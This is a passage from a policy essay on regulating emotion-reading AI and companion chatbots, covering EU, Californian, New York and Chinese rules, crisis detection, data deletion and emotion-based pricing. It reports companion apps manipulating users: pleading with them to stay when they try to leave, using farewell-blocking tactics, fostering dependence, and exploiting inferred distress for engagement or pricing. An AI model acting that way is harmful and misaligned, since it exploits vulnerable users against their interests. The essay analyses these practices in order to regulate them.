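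The regulator might not need a document showing that someone at the company planned the manipulation. The Article covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, and a recital adds that the provider need not have intended the harm. If the pleading had emerged from training without anyone asking for it, the company could still argue that it had not manipulated users "purposefully". That argument would be much weaker if the company had tested its app, found the pleading and left it in place.

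Article 5(1)(b) forbids systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because they are young or old, have a disability or are in a "specific social or economic situation", even without a manipulative technique. The ban again requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. A child would qualify by age, and a user with severe depression might qualify by disability. Loneliness isn't listed, though a lawyer could describe it as a "specific social situation". But the Act's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, who are vulnerable because of lasting circumstances.

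The listed vulnerabilities are a poor fit for emotion reading, which is most useful for finding temporary vulnerability. An app that offers a subscription to a healthy, financially secure adult on the evening after a break-up exploits a vulnerability that may last only a few days. Both prohibitions would be hard to apply in this case, because the user has no listed vulnerability and has lost only the price of a subscription.

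### Rules written for companion apps

Lawmakers in California, New York and China have written rules for AI companions. California's Senate Bill 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025). It excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't help the caller. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review (2025). The bill lets people injured by a breach sue (California Legislature, *CA SB243*), a right that lawmakers removed from AB 1883 before it passed.

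New York's slightly older law applies to systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalised conversation, as Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Users can't sue under it, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

China's rules go furthest. Five government departments issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). The final text covers services that imitate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction (City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). These services may not flatter users excessively to make them emotionally dependent, or psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner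 or relative.

| | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly requires or decided | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure of AI, a suicide protocol, extra protection for minors | Injured users can sue |
| New York | In force since 5 November 2025 | Disclosure of AI, detection of suicidal statements, referral to crisis services | Up to $15,000 a day |
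| China | In force since 15 July 2026 | Limits on manipulation and dependence, intervention in emergencies, freedom to leave | Fines up to 200,000 yuan, suspension |
| Italy, Replika | Fine announced in May 2025 | Failings in data protection and age checks | €5 million |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry opened in September 2025 | Companies must answer questions about their companions | No penalty in itself |

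The Chinese rules are the only ones in the table that deal directly with farewells. When a user asks to leave, whether by button, voice or keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. On its face, this forbids all six of the tactics De Freitas and colleagues found. A regulator could check compliance by saying goodbye to an app 200 times, as the researchers did, without having to prove that anyone came to harm. A provider might argue, however, that "I think I'll log off now" is a remark rather than a request to leave.

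The Chinese rules also forbid providers from making it a goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce addiction. This ban addresses targets that users can't discover for themselves. It is much harder to enforce than the rule on farewells, because a company can describe the same target as "customer satisfaction". But providers do have to submit a safety assessment before launch, and again if they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

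The fines are small, with a maximum of about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). That maximum applies when a breach has harmed someone's life or health and no other law sets a penalty. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would worry a large company much more than a fine. App stores must act against apps that break the rules, for example with a warning, suspension or removal. The law firm thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

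The Italian case relied on ordinary data protection law. In February 2023 Italy's regulator ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It later fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no effective way to keep children out. It also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model. The decision didn't establish that Replika manipulated anyone's emotions, but it shows that a regulator can act against a text-based companion without waiting for the AI Act.

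The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into chatbots could reveal more about companies' motives. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement, how they use what people tell their chatbots and how they monitor harm to children. The commission can compel companies to produce internal information that users never see, and it used the same legal power in its study of surveillance pricing. However, the inquiry doesn't oblige companies to change anything.

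### Protecting users by reading them

Several of these rules protect distressed users by requiring companies to detect distress. In New York, an AI companion must have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal ideation or self-harm and for referring them to crisis services, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). California also requires a suicide protocol. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may have to monitor conversations to comply, and perhaps keep sensitive information about users' mental health.

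The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), a draft published for comment, would have required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the product. The final version drops that wording and requires providers to identify "safety risks" to users. But it also requires them to generate calming replies when they detect extreme mood swings, and to remind users that they are talking to AI when they detect signs of excessive dependence. Providers can hardly detect either without assessing users' emotions or habits.

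How much a company has to read users' emotions depends on what the law requires it to detect. A user who writes "I want to kill myself" has chosen to say so, and responding requires little inference about hidden feelings. To detect mood swings, the company has to compare messages. Dependence is harder still to detect because it develops over weeks, so the company has to keep some sort of history. A system that can detect dependence is more useful than one that only responds to explicit statements, both to a worried parent and to a company that wants to know which users will find it hardest to leave.

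董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that China's rules identify vulnerable people too crudely and should take users' mental state into account. They have a point, since a healthy 70-year-old may need less protection than a depressed 30-year-old. However, an app can check age once, at registration, but would have to keep assessing mental state.

An app that looks for suicidal users has to choose its response carefully, because it will raise false alarms. Suppose that 150 of an app's 100,000 users are suicidal in a given week, and that its detector finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 135 suicidal users and about 1,000 others, so only 12 per cent of the alarms would be right. If the app responds by showing the number of a crisis line, about 1,000 people see a message they don't need. China's rules require the provider to contact the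 user's guardian or emergency contact in an evident emergency. Doing that for the same alarms would mean telling about 1,000 families that a relative who wasn't suicidal might be. A company should therefore demand much stronger evidence before contacting someone else than before showing a crisis line number.

From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, as Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains. These reports won't show how many referrals were false alarms. A high count might mean that an app has many suicidal users, or that it shows the hotline number to users who only mention a bad day.

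### Purpose limits and deletion

One safeguard would let companies detect distress but restrict how they use the result. Such a purpose limit might allow a suicide alert to trigger an offer of help but forbid its use for advertising, pricing or customer retention. To help enforce the limit, a company could run the detector separately, keep its results where product and marketing staff can't reach them, and record who looks at them.

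A purpose limit works better for a separate detector than for the companion itself. The model that writes the replies also has to detect much about the user's mood, and nobody can isolate that information in a locked database. A purpose limit on the safety alert would not stop the model from using the same distress to make its next message more engaging. The limit would therefore have to cover what the company trains the model to achieve, as China's ban on certain goals is meant to do.

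Deleting data leaves a company with less to misuse later. An app that only had to respond to suicidal statements could show the crisis line, add one to a counter and delete the alert. The counter would be enough for California's annual report. An app that has to notice growing dependence must keep some data longer. Each person's daily hours of use might be enough, and they reveal much less than conversations do.

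Deleting everything immediately would also make mistakes impossible to investigate. An auditor couldn't find the suicidal users whom the detector had missed, and a family suing over a death would have no record of the conversations to show a court. A reasonable compromise would be to keep flagged conversations for a short, fixed period in a store that only safety staff and auditors can open. Under City-Yuwa's text, Chinese users can delete their chat history, but providers must retain network logs as the law demands, so deleting the history may not erase every trace.

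The Chinese rules also limit training, which matters because a deleted conversation may already have influenced a model. Providers need a user's separate consent before they train on conversations that contain sensitive personal information, unless other laws provide otherwise. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft would have required consent for training on any of a user's conversations. Under the final version, someone has to decide which conversations are sensitive, which probably means using more software to analyze them.

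Of the two approaches, purpose limits seem more promising, because they leave the detector working while forbidding the uses that people have most reason to fear. But outsiders can't see whether a company obeys them. Some protections avoid the conflict because they don't require reading emotions. A companion app could keep a link to a crisis line on the screen for everyone. China requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, which an app can provide with only a clock. These measures won't help people who ignore them, so they can replace only some detection.

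### Processing on the device

A watch or phone can analyse a person's voice or heartbeat without sending the recording to a company. The company then has no recording to leak, sell or hand over to the police. Of the safeguards described here, on-device processing comes closest to preventing emotion reading, because the result can also stay on the device.

How well on-device processing protects users depends on what leaves the device. The seller in the earlier pricing example needed only a yes or no for each buyer, so a phone could delete the recording, send the word "desperate" and leave the seller no worse off. Software on the device could even choose the offer. A company that advertises on-device processing should therefore say whether the results also stay on the device.

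Running the model on the device may also reduce accuracy, because the most capable voice models generally run in data centres and a device may have to use a smaller one. The EU's rules give little incentive to accept this loss of accuracy, because the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* treat a mood-tracking watch as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. And if the wearer runs the system privately, with no company involved after the sale, there may be no deployer to give the notice that Article 50(3) requires.

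### Showing people the inference

A company with a dedicated emotion classifier could show callers its estimate and let them delete or correct it, though a correction would reveal how they really feel. Of the measures here, this does the most to let people see what the system inferred about them. A caller could learn, for example, that a bad phone line had made them sound furious.

A general voice model may not produce a separate estimate of the caller's emotions that the company could display. The company could ask the model how the caller sounds, but the experiments on introspection give little reason to trust that its answer would match whatever shaped its replies. The company could add a separate classifier, but its estimate might differ from whatever the voice model was acting on. To show people the inferences that actually affect the replies, a company might have to design the system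 around them from the start.

A visible label could also affect the emotion it describes. *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* (Kim, 2026) cites research by Lieberman and colleagues suggesting that searching for a word for a feeling helps people regulate it. If a screen shows "anxious" before someone has worked out how they feel, they may lose part of that benefit, even if the label is correct. It would be better to show the label when people ask for it or after they have described the feeling themselves.

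Kim's Interpretive Override Score is the share of conversational turns in which a system offers an emotional interpretation before the user has given one. If a user writes "my sister hasn't rung" and the companion replies "you must feel abandoned", that turn counts. In a simulation, safeguards reduced the score from 32.4 to 14.1 per cent. The essay attributes the fall to a notice and an option to opt out, while the abstract of the original paper credits a system of policy constraints, so it isn't clear which design a company should copy. A simulation also can't show how real users would respond, and a planned test with 48 people had not taken place when the paper appeared.

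The score also doesn't detect when a chatbot summarises what a user has said in more polished and confident language, as 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages did in research by Moore and colleagues that Kim discusses. For example, a user who writes "I don't know, it's just weird with her lately" might receive a sentence about feeling distant from her sister. The score doesn't rise because the chatbot has introduced no new emotion, but the summary may have settled something the user was still deciding.

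A bigger problem is that the score counts only what a system says about emotions, not what it infers. A companion that never named a feeling could score zero while using its estimate of the user's mood to choose every reply. If regulators rewarded low scores, companies might make their systems mention emotions less often without reducing how much they infer. The score is useful for protecting people's own interpretations, but users would need another way to find out what the system had inferred.

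### Standards and bans on particular uses

The engineering association IEEE published a voluntary standard, IEEE 7014, in 2024. It sets out ethical considerations and practices for "emulated empathy", meaning systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotional states. A hospital buying such a system could write the standard into the contract and ask the vendor for evidence that it had followed it. But a company could follow good procedures, such as consulting users and documenting its choices carefully, and still produce a detector that misreads older people's faces.

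A ban on using inferred emotions for pricing or persuasion would be more direct. The phone company could still analyse the caller's voice, but it couldn't charge more to people who sounded desperate. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, the ban wouldn't require proof of significant harm in each case. The law would need to distinguish forbidden persuasion from ordinary help, since a tutor that encourages a frustrated student is also using emotion to influence behaviour. Pricing is easier to define and probably the better place to start.

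Regulators could enforce a ban on pricing by emotion without understanding the model, by placing matched test calls in calm and desperate voices. If the company made its expensive offer to 10 per cent of calm callers and 20 per cent of desperate ones, about 200 calls in each voice would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. This is cheap enough for a regulator to repeat every year. A companion app that adapts to one person over months would be harder to test, because testers would have to maintain hundreds of long relationships with it.

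If a law banned only the use of emotion to set prices, sellers could still use other signs of need, such as a low phone battery or a request for rush delivery. A wider rule against charging people more because they seem desperate would cover those signs, but it would also affect some ordinary practices, such as charging more for urgent repairs. Lawmakers would have to decide whether they object to reading emotions in particular or to taking advantage of people in need, however a company learns of that need.
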